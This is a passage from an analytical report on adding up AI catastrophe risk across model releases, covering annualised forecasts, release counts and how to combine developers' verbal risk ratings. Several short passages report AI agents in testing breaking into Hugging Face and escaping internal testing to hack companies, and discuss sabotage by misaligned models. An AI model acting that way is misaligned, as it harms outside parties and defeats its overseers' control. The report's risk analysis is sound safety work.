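| Risk of at least one catastrophe | 0.1% at release | 0.05% a year, two years in service | 0.05% a year, never withdrawn |
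|---|---|---|---|
| In year 1 | 3.0% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| In year 2 | 3.0% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| In year 3 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| In year 10 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Over all ten years | 25.9% | 23.7% | 52.8% |
| In year 11, after releases stop | 0% | 2.2% | 13.9% |

If the risk continues while a model is in service, the early years look safer because few models are running yet. Sixty models are still running when releases stop at the end of the tenth year, so the rest of the 25.9% risk falls in the next two years. A government that halted all releases would end a one-off risk at once, but a continuing risk would fall only as existing models left service, unless the government ordered developers to withdraw them.

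The last column roughly describes models whose developers have published the weights, because nobody can withdraw a model that anyone can copy. It is probably too pessimistic, since most users move to newer models, and an old model with few users should be less dangerous than it was at its peak. The hazard may also fall as the developer repairs weaknesses, or rise as people discover how to get around the model's safeguards. When the hazard changes over time, the analyst adds it up over the model's life.

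How much developers can reduce a model's risk after release also depends on which kind of risk it carries. If the risk continues, they can halve the annual risk by withdrawing each model after one year instead of two, with the same number of releases. If the risk falls entirely on the first day, withdrawing the model early does not reduce it.

### Published forecasts on an annual scale

The largest recent set of forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record of prediction. In May and June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (currently over 800 million people) within a five-year period. The median expert's answer was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

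In September 2026 the institute put a similar question to four leading AI models, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Their median answers were 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The institute justifies asking AI models partly by a July 2026 test in which a model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of forecasting questions.

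The Irish Times also reports that in 2023 nine forecasters estimated a 30.5% probability that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. In the table below, "by 2030" means by the end of that year, and the last column gives the constant annual risk that would produce each total.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Stated probability | Constant annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert on the panel | May–June 2026 | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people | 0.3% by 2030 | 0.07% |
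| Median expert on the panel | May–June 2026 | Same | 2% by 2050 | 0.08% |
| Median of four AI models | September 2026 | AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of people | 6% by 2050 | 0.25% |
| Nine forecasters | 2023 | AI kills most of humanity | 30.5% by 2200 | 0.2% |
| Hinton | December 2024 | AI ends humanity | 10–20% in 30 years | 0.35–0.74% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Over 10% in 10 years | Over 1% |

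Converting the estimates to annual risk changes their order. The 30.5% estimate is the largest stated probability in the table, but it covers such a long period that its annual risk is about a fifth of Hubinger's. The estimates are also for different events, and the gaps would be wider if they were for the same one. Hubinger's annual figure is more than twelve times the panel's, although he is predicting a much worse event.

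The annual risk in every row is also well below the running example's 3%. If thirty releases a year shared all the risk equally, the panel's figure for 2050 would mean about 0.003% per release, Hinton's range 0.012% to 0.025%, and Hubinger's at least 0.035%. But the example's catastrophes include many events far smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity, and estimates depend heavily on size. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the same panel's estimates for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the probability by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster at 70%. The experts' 62% works out to 3.9% a year, almost fifty times the panel's rate for the larger catastrophe. Judging by this panel, the example's 0.1% per release would be high for the death of a tenth of humanity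 but close to the estimate for the smaller event.

### Why a constant annual rate is a poor reading

The last column of the table is useful for comparing forecasts, but it is a poor guide to the risk next year. This is clearest in the AI models' forecasts, which cover four periods. A constant 0.25% a year would match their 6% by 2050, but it is twenty-five times their forecast for the first twelve months.

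Forecasts for successive dates give a risk rate for each interval between them. If the survival probability is 99.53% up to 2030 and 94% up to 2050, the chance of surviving the twenty years in between is 0.94 ÷ 0.9953, or 94.4%. This is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.29% a year.

| Annual risk in each interval | Median of four AI models | Median expert | Median expert, if AI progress is rapid |
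|---|---|---|---|
| First twelve months | 0.01% | Not available | Not available |
| From then to the end of 2030 | 0.14% | 0.07% | 0.22% |
| 2031–2050 | 0.29% | 0.09% | 0.21% |
| 2051–2100 | 0.14% | 0.06% | 0.11% |

The experts' figures for 2030 run from the date of the survey. The AI models' risk climbs steeply, peaks somewhere before 2050 and then halves. The experts' risk in the second column is much flatter, but this doesn't show that the rate is constant, because the column blends their forecasts for different speeds of AI progress. The third column uses their forecasts for rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. They give a 1% risk by 2030 in that case, but only 0.08% if progress is slow. All these interval rates are also rough, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the next.

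The risk presumably also depends on when very capable systems appear. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work) by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. If the danger comes mainly from such systems, there should be little risk before they exist and more afterwards.

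Hubinger's figure is the hardest to spread evenly across years. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence, an AI smarter than any human, aligned with human aims. If he is thinking of one dangerous transition within the decade, most of his 10% would fall in the few years around it, and the years after a safe transition might have very little risk. Extending his 1% a year to a lifetime of 80 years would give a 57% risk of extinction, which he has not claimed.

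### Objections to the figures

Critics doubt that these forecasts are worth converting. In October 2026 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor republished an essay from 2024 under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that people trust probabilities because most published ones come from tested methods, but estimates of extinction from AI do not. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, they note, nobody would take the number seriously without evidence. They add that governments must be able to explain to the public why they impose costly rules, and cannot do so by citing a forecaster's intuition. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel.

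Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who describe themselves as long-standing supporters of technological progress without special expertise in AI, raise similar doubts in a 2026 essay. They want analysts to examine the actual path to each catastrophe, and the assumptions and mathematics behind claims that look precise. They also argue that extinction is the wrong test. They cite a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, even though such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. They also say that every prominent incident of AI systems misbehaving has involved models in training or testing, and they see no clear evidence of such dangerous behaviour in commercial products with reasonable safeguards.

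The objection about extinction applies to Hinton's and Hubinger's figures but much less to the panel's, which cover the death of a tenth of humanity and, separately, events that kill as few as fifty people. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would count toward the panel's figures if AI caused it. The choice of unit also matters because AI can cause harm without a public release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and did real harm there. A forecast of all AI-caused harm per year would include this incident, but multiplying the number of public releases by a per-release risk would leave it out.

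The essay's demand for a path to catastrophe is harder to meet. A short post on X gives a critic nothing to examine, and converting the figure to an annual rate adds no evidence. Risk analysts' step-by-step models of cyberattacks come closer, although their inputs are still largely judgements.

Narayanan and Kapoor's central point is also hard to answer. As Harford notes, we can't test a prediction of extinction by waiting to see whether it comes true. Hinton recently called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Forecasts of smaller losses can be tested, though. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks its AI models about these, and Harford thinks their record might reveal something about the larger risks. If the experts are right about events that kill at least fifty people or cost $100 billion, about one should happen every 25 years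 on average, and sooner if AI progress is rapid. Observing several in a few years, or none in fifty, would be evidence about that forecast, but much weaker evidence about the risk of a tenth of humanity dying, because nobody knows how quickly the frequency of AI disasters falls as their size increases.

Forecasters also disagree too widely for any one estimate to settle much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of worried experts gave a 20% probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while a group of sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. In an Irish Times interview, the philosopher Carissa Véliz took such gaps to mean that the predictions reveal little about the world. The gap still matters for the total risk, because whichever group is right is right about every release.

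Despite these objections, converting risks to the same period can show that two estimates contradict each other. For instance, a 0.1% chance of human extinction from each of thirty releases a year is far too high to be consistent with the panel's estimate of a 2% chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050, though the comparison doesn't show which estimate is wrong.

### How the stated period changes people's judgement

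People are bad at estimating repeated risks without help. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people bets on drawing coloured marbles from bags, with each marble returned before the next draw. Most preferred a single draw with a 50% chance of winning to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag with 10% red marbles, even though the second bet wins 52% of the time. They also preferred a bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles, which wins only 48% of the time, to the same single draw. The usual explanation is that people start from the chance on one draw and do not adjust it far enough.

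Direct questions about cumulative risk produce similar errors. *Understanding Cumulative Risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2010) reports that only one or two people in a hundred found the right answer in a study by Doyle (1997). De La Maza, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, asked people about floods and found two distinct groups, one that severely underestimated the cumulative risk and one that moderately overestimated it. People who add up the annual risks would overestimate it, and Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015), in *Is there something special with probabilities?*, note that people tend to combine information by adding. In the flood study, the underestimators took more chances when choosing whether to insure. Giving people the cumulative risk for a relevant period instead of the annual risk improved both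 their estimates and their choices.

The best-known experiment of this kind concerns seat belts, which few American drivers wore in the 1970s, although most knew that they worked. In *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) estimated that one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. They took a lifetime of driving to be 40,000 trips (800 a year for fifty years), over which the chance of a fatal accident is about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33%.

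They recruited 79 people, most of them students, through a university newspaper in Oregon and randomly assigned them to see the risks either per trip or over a lifetime of 40,000 trips. Four of the 41 people in the per-trip group (about 10%) thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear one more often. Support for compulsory protection, by seat belts or airbags, was 54% in the per-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group. When the researchers later showed everyone both versions, 80% found the lifetime version more convincing.

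It is unclear how much of the difference came from the numbers, because the two groups also read opposite advice. The first group read that seat belts were "just not necessary" because the risk per trip was so small, and the second read that they were "quite important". The study also measured what people said they would do, and Slovic and colleagues warn that a driver who completes one safe trip after another may soon lose interest in wearing a seat belt.

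Later experiments separate the number from the advice and involve real money. Chaudhry and colleagues describe one by Webb and Shu (2017), in which people chose between losing $4 for certain and playing a gamble fifty times. Each play cost 10 cents with 90% probability and 50 cents with 10% probability, so fifty plays cost $7 on average. People who saw the spread of possible totals chose the certain loss more often.

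Chaudhry and colleagues then ran six high-stakes experiments to test whether the effect of showing people the cumulative probability lasts when they decide repeatedly and see the result each time, as homeowners do when they renew their insurance every year. Earlier research had suggested that people come to ignore a stated probability once they have their own experience, and with rare disasters that experience is usually that nothing happens. The effect lasted and stayed the same size. A developer that releases a model every few months and usually sees no disaster is in a similar position, although it has no measured probability to look at.

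The six experiments also tested whether people respond only to the larger number or also notice the longer period. A 26% chance of a flood over 30 years means almost seven times as much risk per year as a 26% chance over 200 years, so a reader who looks only at the percentage would treat very different risks alike. Chaudhry and colleagues found that the size of the probability strongly influenced people's responses, but that people were less sensitive to it when the period was longer.

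## How many releases there are to count

The calculations so far have assumed thirty releases a year. Researchers have forecast the number of releases, *N*, from trends in computing power. Another way to estimate it is to count launches in company announcements. The two methods give very different numbers, mainly because they count different things.

### Forecasts from computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Lawmakers base thresholds on training compute because it is easy to measure and roughly tracks capability. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, and a US framework from the last days of the Biden administration set its threshold at 10²⁶.

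Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass these thresholds. They start with the total compute that developers will use for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 from a study of chip supply and 6.3 from past growth in training compute. They give the first three times the weight of the second, a choice they call subjective. They assume that 40% of the total goes to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to uses such as answering customers' requests and running experiments.

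Kumar and Manning then divide the training compute among models. The largest model of the year usually takes between 5% and 50% of it. At most two developers can train a model that size if it takes half the compute, and at most twenty can if it takes 5%. Models within a factor of ten of the largest receive about 90% of the compute, and models in the next tenfold size band receive about 9%, which matches the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Kumar and Manning fill each band with models of random size until its compute runs out, then count the models above each threshold. They ran this process 1,000 times with different random values. The table gives the median, with the range that contains 90% of the runs in brackets.

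| Models counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models so far above 10²⁵ operations | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models so far above 10²⁶ | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models within a factor of 3 of the largest | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |
| New models within a factor of 10 | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
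| New models within a factor of 32 | 20 (12–39) | 22 (11–46) | 24 (11–50) | 23 (11–55) |

The first two rows are running totals, so the number of releases each year is the difference between one column and the next. For the 10²⁵ threshold, that is about 32 new models in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The other rows barely change from year to year, at roughly 7, 15 and 21–22 new models a year. This is mostly a result of the method, which gives the largest model the same share of the total each year, on average, and always divides the rest in the same way, so the number of models close to the largest changes little.

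Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and all the actual counts fell within its 90% ranges. This gives the method only limited support, because they had fitted it to data from the same years and the ranges are wide. For 2023, the range for models within a factor of ten of the largest was 5 to 35, and the actual number was 11.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead starts from how much developers will invest in the largest training run. It forecasts about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24. By 2030 the median is 235, with 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms. The median number of new models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the largest model's compute is 11, with 3 if investment stalls and 56 if it booms. The two forecasts agree fairly well, but both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable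 models, so any gaps in it would affect both.

Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10²⁵, the newest from mid-2025, and another 22 that might be above it. Kumar and Manning's medians were 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, so 33 is about what they would have expected by the middle of the year. But the list already had 30 models when they published in April 2025, so the match hardly tests the forecast. The count is also uncertain because developers often don't disclose their training compute. Epoch AI then estimates it from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. One of the 33, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training.

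A fixed compute threshold also becomes a worse guide to danger over time, because developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. If the factor is three, a model trained in 2028 with 4 × 10²³ operations could match a 2025 model that needed 10²⁵, and a count based on the 10²⁵ threshold would miss it. Many models are that small. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 that were probably trained with more than 10²³ operations, and only 156 of them met its criteria for being notable.

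### Announced releases in 2026

Company announcements give a more direct count. Anthropic's record is the easiest to follow because its *Release notes* date every launch in its Claude apps. They list eleven model launches between 5 February and 7 October 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds a twelfth on 9 November. The notes leave out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered in April to invited organisations for defensive security work. The table shows how the total for the same ten months depends on what counts as a release.

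| What counts as a release | Anthropic's 2026 total, to 9 November |
|---|---|
| Only new whole-number versions (Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) | 3 |
| Every launch in the release notes, plus Fable 5.2 | 12 |
| The same, plus Mythos Preview | 13 |
| The same, with Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 counted separately from the Fable models | 16 |
| The same, plus Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff use | 17 |

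Thirteen models in just over ten months is about fifteen a year, which equals Kumar and Manning's median for all the world's new models within a factor of ten of the largest. Some of Anthropic's models may come from the same original training run, and Epoch AI would count those as one model. For example, it counts DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

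The pace of releases has also risen. According to the systems-analysis.ru wiki page *Anthropic's large language models*, Anthropic released six named models in 2023, six in 2024, seven in 2025 and sixteen so far in 2026.

Other developers are releasing models quickly too. The Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, a newsletter from July 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 all launched in one week. It also mentions Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July. Six developers therefore had a new model at around the same time, although Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 were, according to the newsletter, some months behind the leaders.

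*Frontier Models H1 2026 Retrospective* (2026), by the marketing agency Digital Applied, gives a rough count of more than twenty models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek between January and mid-May, a rate of over fifty a year. Only four of these can be Anthropic's, so the other three companies must average more than five each. The agency probably included small and specialised models.

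OpenAI's announcements show how hard it is to decide which releases to count. In autumn 2026 the company's *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent updates. Two concern new versions of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that kept their old names, and one describes GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the system card, or safety document, for GPT-6 Astra. Others cover GPT-6 Cyber, an image generator and a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. A count of new frontier models might include two of the eight, while a count of everything OpenAI documents would include them all.

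### What counts as one release

Minor versions make the largest difference to the count. Anthropic released five Opus models between February and September 2026, about one every two months. Some changes do not get a new number, and a count of model names misses them. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it is "continually iterating" on its models, so the figures for an older model may come from a newer snapshot than the one first released.

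Counting names can also give too high a total. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are one underlying model with different safeguards, though Anthropic made separate decisions about who could use each version and how. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. When Anthropic launched the first pair in June, Fable 5 passed high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

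A release can also happen in stages. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners about two weeks before the public launch. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended access three days later because of a US export-control order, and restored it on 1 July. If a release is defined as a decision to put a model into use, the restoration could count as a second release of the same model.

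Some models never reach the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* describes one that appears more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic's staff use it heavily for programming and generating data, but the company has no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory models it does not intend to release. Outsiders can't count these models, and Kumar and Manning's forecast leaves them out.

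Leaving internal models out of a risk calculation is harder to justify because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's models also got out of internal testing and hacked companies. An analyst who cannot count internal models could include their risk in the *p* of each public release, or add a separate annual risk for each developer. Either would be better than assuming that internal models pose no risk.

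Anyone counting releases also has to decide whether to include models with published weights, which usually trail the best closed models. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the strongest open-weight model on its cybersecurity index in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where the closed models had been six to seven months earlier. A count limited to models near the frontier would leave it out, but if the closed models of that spring were dangerous enough to count, so is GLM-5.3. Another decision is how to treat the copies that other people modify. Epoch AI counts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B once and ignores its many variants. That is sensible, because nobody could list them all, but the *p* for the original release then has to cover whatever people do with the variants.

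### Matching the count to the probability

The probability assigned to each release has to change with the counting rule, because the rule does not affect how dangerous the models are. Suppose an analyst thinks that one model sold under two names carries a 0.1% risk in total. If she lists the names as separate releases, their probabilities must combine to 0.1%, perhaps 0.04% for the public version and 0.06% for the restricted one. If she gives each of them 0.1%, she doubles her estimate of the total risk.

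Counting releases more finely without lowering the per-release risk *p* overstates the cumulative risk, and the error can become large over a long series. Splitting each of the 300 releases in the running example in two while leaving *p* at 0.1% raises the cumulative risk from 25.9% to 45.1%. With 600 releases at 0.05% each, it is still 25.9%. Counting only major versions, with a *p* that covers only the model as it was on launch day, understates the risk because it leaves out every later update.

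Splitting the risk is harder for successive versions than for two names, because a new version may bring new danger. If the risk comes from months of use, and each Opus model takes over its predecessor's users, the five Opus models of 2026 together carry about as much risk as one equally dangerous model in service for the same period. But if the risk comes from first giving a newly trained system access to the world, each version adds its own. Versions also overlap. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that developers could use Opus 4.1 until 5 August 2026, exactly a year after its release and after Anthropic had launched six newer Opus and Fable models.

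A modified model could also be counted as a new release only if the modification changes the risk. Epoch AI reports that discussions about the EU's AI Act in 2025 were moving toward covering a modified model separately only if it "significantly" changed the original's level of risk. This excludes trivial updates, but someone has to assess each update before deciding whether to count it.

### A range for ten years

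The forecasts stop at 2028 or 2030, so any ten-year figure is an extrapolation. The table extends five counting rules to ten years. The last column gives the *p* at which each rule produces the running example's cumulative risk of 25.9%.

| What counts as a release | Releases per year | Over ten years | Matching *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models within a factor of 3 of the largest | 7 | 70 | 0.43% |
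| New models within a factor of 10 | 15 | 150 | 0.20% |
| New models within a factor of 32 | 22 | 220 | 0.14% |
| The running example | 30 | 300 | 0.10% |
| New models above 10²⁵ operations | 32 in 2026, then 8 more each year | 680 | 0.044% |
| Every named version from six developers | About 110 | About 1,100 | 0.027% |

The 10²⁵ row continues the growth in Kumar and Manning's medians beyond 2028. The last row assumes that six developers all release models as often as Anthropic did in 2026, which is probably too high for some of them. Much of the spread from 70 to 1,100 comes from the choice of counting rule, but the number is uncertain even under a single rule. Kumar and Manning's 90% range for models within a factor of ten of the largest is 7 to 35 for 2028, or 70 to 350 over a decade at a constant yearly rate. They also note that regulation could make developers less willing to release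 models it covers. If *N* grows instead, a fixed ceiling on the total risk allows less risk per release.

The running example's 300 is therefore a reasonable middle figure. It is twice the forecast for new models within a factor of ten of the largest, and less than a third of the count of every named version. One way to reach it is to assume that six developers each release five substantially new models a year. The 0.1% risk then has to cover everything that follows from each model, including its minor updates, any restricted version and its use inside the company before launch.

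## Which per-release figures can be added

Calculating cumulative risk requires a probability for each release. The probabilities must all refer to the same kind of catastrophe, and no two may include the same risk. Developers mostly publish other things, such as ratings in words and comparisons with other companies' models. Some of these could be turned into figures that can be added, but only with information that developers rarely give.

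### Ratings in words

Anthropic has repeatedly rated the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating. The company raised its rating to "low" in the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report*, a broader document that it intends to update every three to six months.

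| Date | What Anthropic rated | Risk from misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low in one copy of the system card, low in another |
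| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates four kinds of catastrophic risk: sabotage by AI models, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and new ones. The ratings in its summary range from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", and none includes a probability or a time period.

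"Very low" could mean 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. Over 300 releases, a 1 in 10,000 risk from each gives a cumulative risk of about 3%, while a 1 in 100 risk from each gives about 95%. Ordinary usage allows both meanings, since most people would call a 1% chance of rain very low but not a 1% chance of a plane crash. The FAA avoids this ambiguity by tying "extremely improbable" to about one in a billion per flight-hour.

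The words also change meaning from one model to the next. Anthropic rated Mythos Preview "very low" while judging it riskier than the models before it, so the phrase covers at least two levels of risk. Anthropic describes the alignment risk from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as still very low in one copy of the June system card and as still low in another. The July rating for Opus 5 refers back to "very low". Anthropic based that rating partly on Opus 5 being no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showing no new worrying behaviour. If the rating for Fable 5 was too low, the one for Opus 5 probably was too.

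A rating can rise even if the company's main argument has not changed. Anthropic said it moved its rating to "low" because recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it more uncertain. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that senior staff disagreed about whether to change the word. Raising a rating because of uncertainty makes sense, because the probability in the formula should be an average over everything that might be true. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01%, but then comes to think there is a one in ten chance that it is really 1%, should use about 0.11%.

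In August, Anthropic also raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", because it had discovered a gap in its precautions that it missed in the earlier assessment. It added that this discovery made it more likely that there were other gaps it didn't know about. An analyst who had already added up the risks of the models released by February would have to revise those figures.

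Verbal risk ratings are hard to add, even within a single assessment, because readers can't check the total as they could with numbers. Anthropic's August assessment divides misalignment risk into parts and argues that each is small, but one part, deliberately engineered misalignment, is rated "low". The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the total must therefore be at least "low". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that its arguments support "very low", unless "low" means "no more than low".

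Outside reviewers have broadly agreed with the ratings. METR accepted the February rating of "very low" for the risk from automated research, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed without later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August misalignment rating for METR, working only from the report's text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up METR's verdict as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. This agreement is some evidence against a high risk. But a reviewer who put the risk per release at 1 in 10,000 and another who put it at 1 in 200 could both agree to "low", and their totals over 300 releases would be 3% and 78%.

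### What a single rating covers

Even if Anthropic defined "very low" as 1 in 1,000, an analyst could not multiply that figure by the number of releases, because not every rating covers exactly one release.

Anthropic says its February *Risk Report* assesses the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff use. The report rates sabotage risk "very low but not negligible", the same rating that Opus 4.6 received on its own. If both ratings stood for the same number, all of Anthropic's other models together would add no sabotage risk. The August misalignment rating, which describes the situation on 15 July, covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, with a short separate section on other models. The 2025 pilot's assessment of Opus 4 could extend to similar models that met certain conditions. Anthropic (2025) found that Opus 4.1 met them but that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

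It makes more sense to combine company-wide ratings by company and period. Six developers each receiving one every six months for ten years would produce 120 ratings to combine instead of 300. If "very low" means 1 in 10,000, the total risk would be 1.2%, and if it means 1 in 100, the total would be 70%. This assumes that each rating covers only the harm that begins in its six months. If a rating covers everything a model ever leads to, a model that stays in service for three rating periods would be counted three times.

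The rated event also differs from the one in the running example. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. But its sabotage rating covers actions that make such an event more likely later, for instance by distorting the results of safety research. The company prioritises sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of sabotage that would raise the risk of a later catastrophe from 10% to 15%. This adds 0.1% of 5 percentage points, or 0.005 points, to the cumulative risk. Entering the full 0.1% in the formula would overstate the contribution twentyfold.

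The August assessment uses yet another quantity. According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), Anthropic defines the risk as the expected total harm from the two covered models after its precautions take effect. Such figures add exactly, like the expected casualties that the FAA uses for rocket launches. Anthropic breaks the total into products of three factors: how likely a kind of misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and what share of that harm the precautions would fail to stop. However, the post lists most of these factors as verbal ratings, and multiplying "low" by "somewhat low" doesn't give a definite number to add.

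### Adding marginal risks

In its reports, Anthropic distinguishes absolute risk from marginal risk. It defines absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Adding this figure for several companies would count the industry several times. It defines marginal risk as the risk its systems add to what other developers' systems already pose.

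Marginal risks can be added exactly under one condition. Let R(0) be the risk of catastrophe over some period before any of the models exists, and R(*k*) the total risk once *k* models exist. If the marginal risk of each model is the total just after its release minus the total just before, then

[R(1) − R(0)] + [R(2) − R(1)] + … + [R(*N*) − R(*N* − 1)] = R(*N*) − R(0)

Every term except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel in what is called a telescoping sum. With three models, R(1) and R(2) cancel, leaving R(3) − R(0). The result does not depend on whether the models are independent or their risks overlap. A different order of release would change the individual figures but not their sum.

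These marginal risks are measured in percentage points of total risk, so they should be added, not put into the product formula. In the running example, the first release adds 0.1 points and the 300th adds only about 0.074, because an earlier release may already have caused a catastrophe. The 300 increments add up to the 25.9% that the formula gives.

The set of increments has to be complete, which is hard to achieve. It must include internal models and models from companies that publish nothing, because a missing model leaves a gap in the chain. The world also changes between releases, for example when criminals become better at using existing models. An analyst can add a term for each such change, but a developer that assesses only its own release has no reason to report it.

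### How fifty acceptable releases add up

Suppose developers may release any model that raises the total risk by less than 0.2 percentage points, and each of fifty releases raises it by 0.1. All fifty releases comply with the rule, and the developers' estimates are correct, but the total still rises by 5 points. The rule doesn't limit the number of releases, so it limits the total risk only if something else limits that number.

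Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, trace this problem to the choice of baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline also includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers don't consistently say which baseline they use. They warn that with post-AI baselines, each model can look safe while the combined risk grows too high. They recommend that developers name their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

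Whether a comparison with a pre-AI baseline would reveal the problem depends on how the risk grows. If each of the fifty models can do everything its predecessors could and slightly more, the newest model alone would produce the whole increase in risk so far.

| | Post-AI baseline | Pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Increase measured for the 1st model | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Increase measured for the 3rd model | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
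| Increase measured for the 50th model | 0.1 points | 5.0 points |
| Models that pass the 0.2-point test | All 50 | Only the first |
| Sum of the 50 measurements | 5.0 points | 127.5 points |

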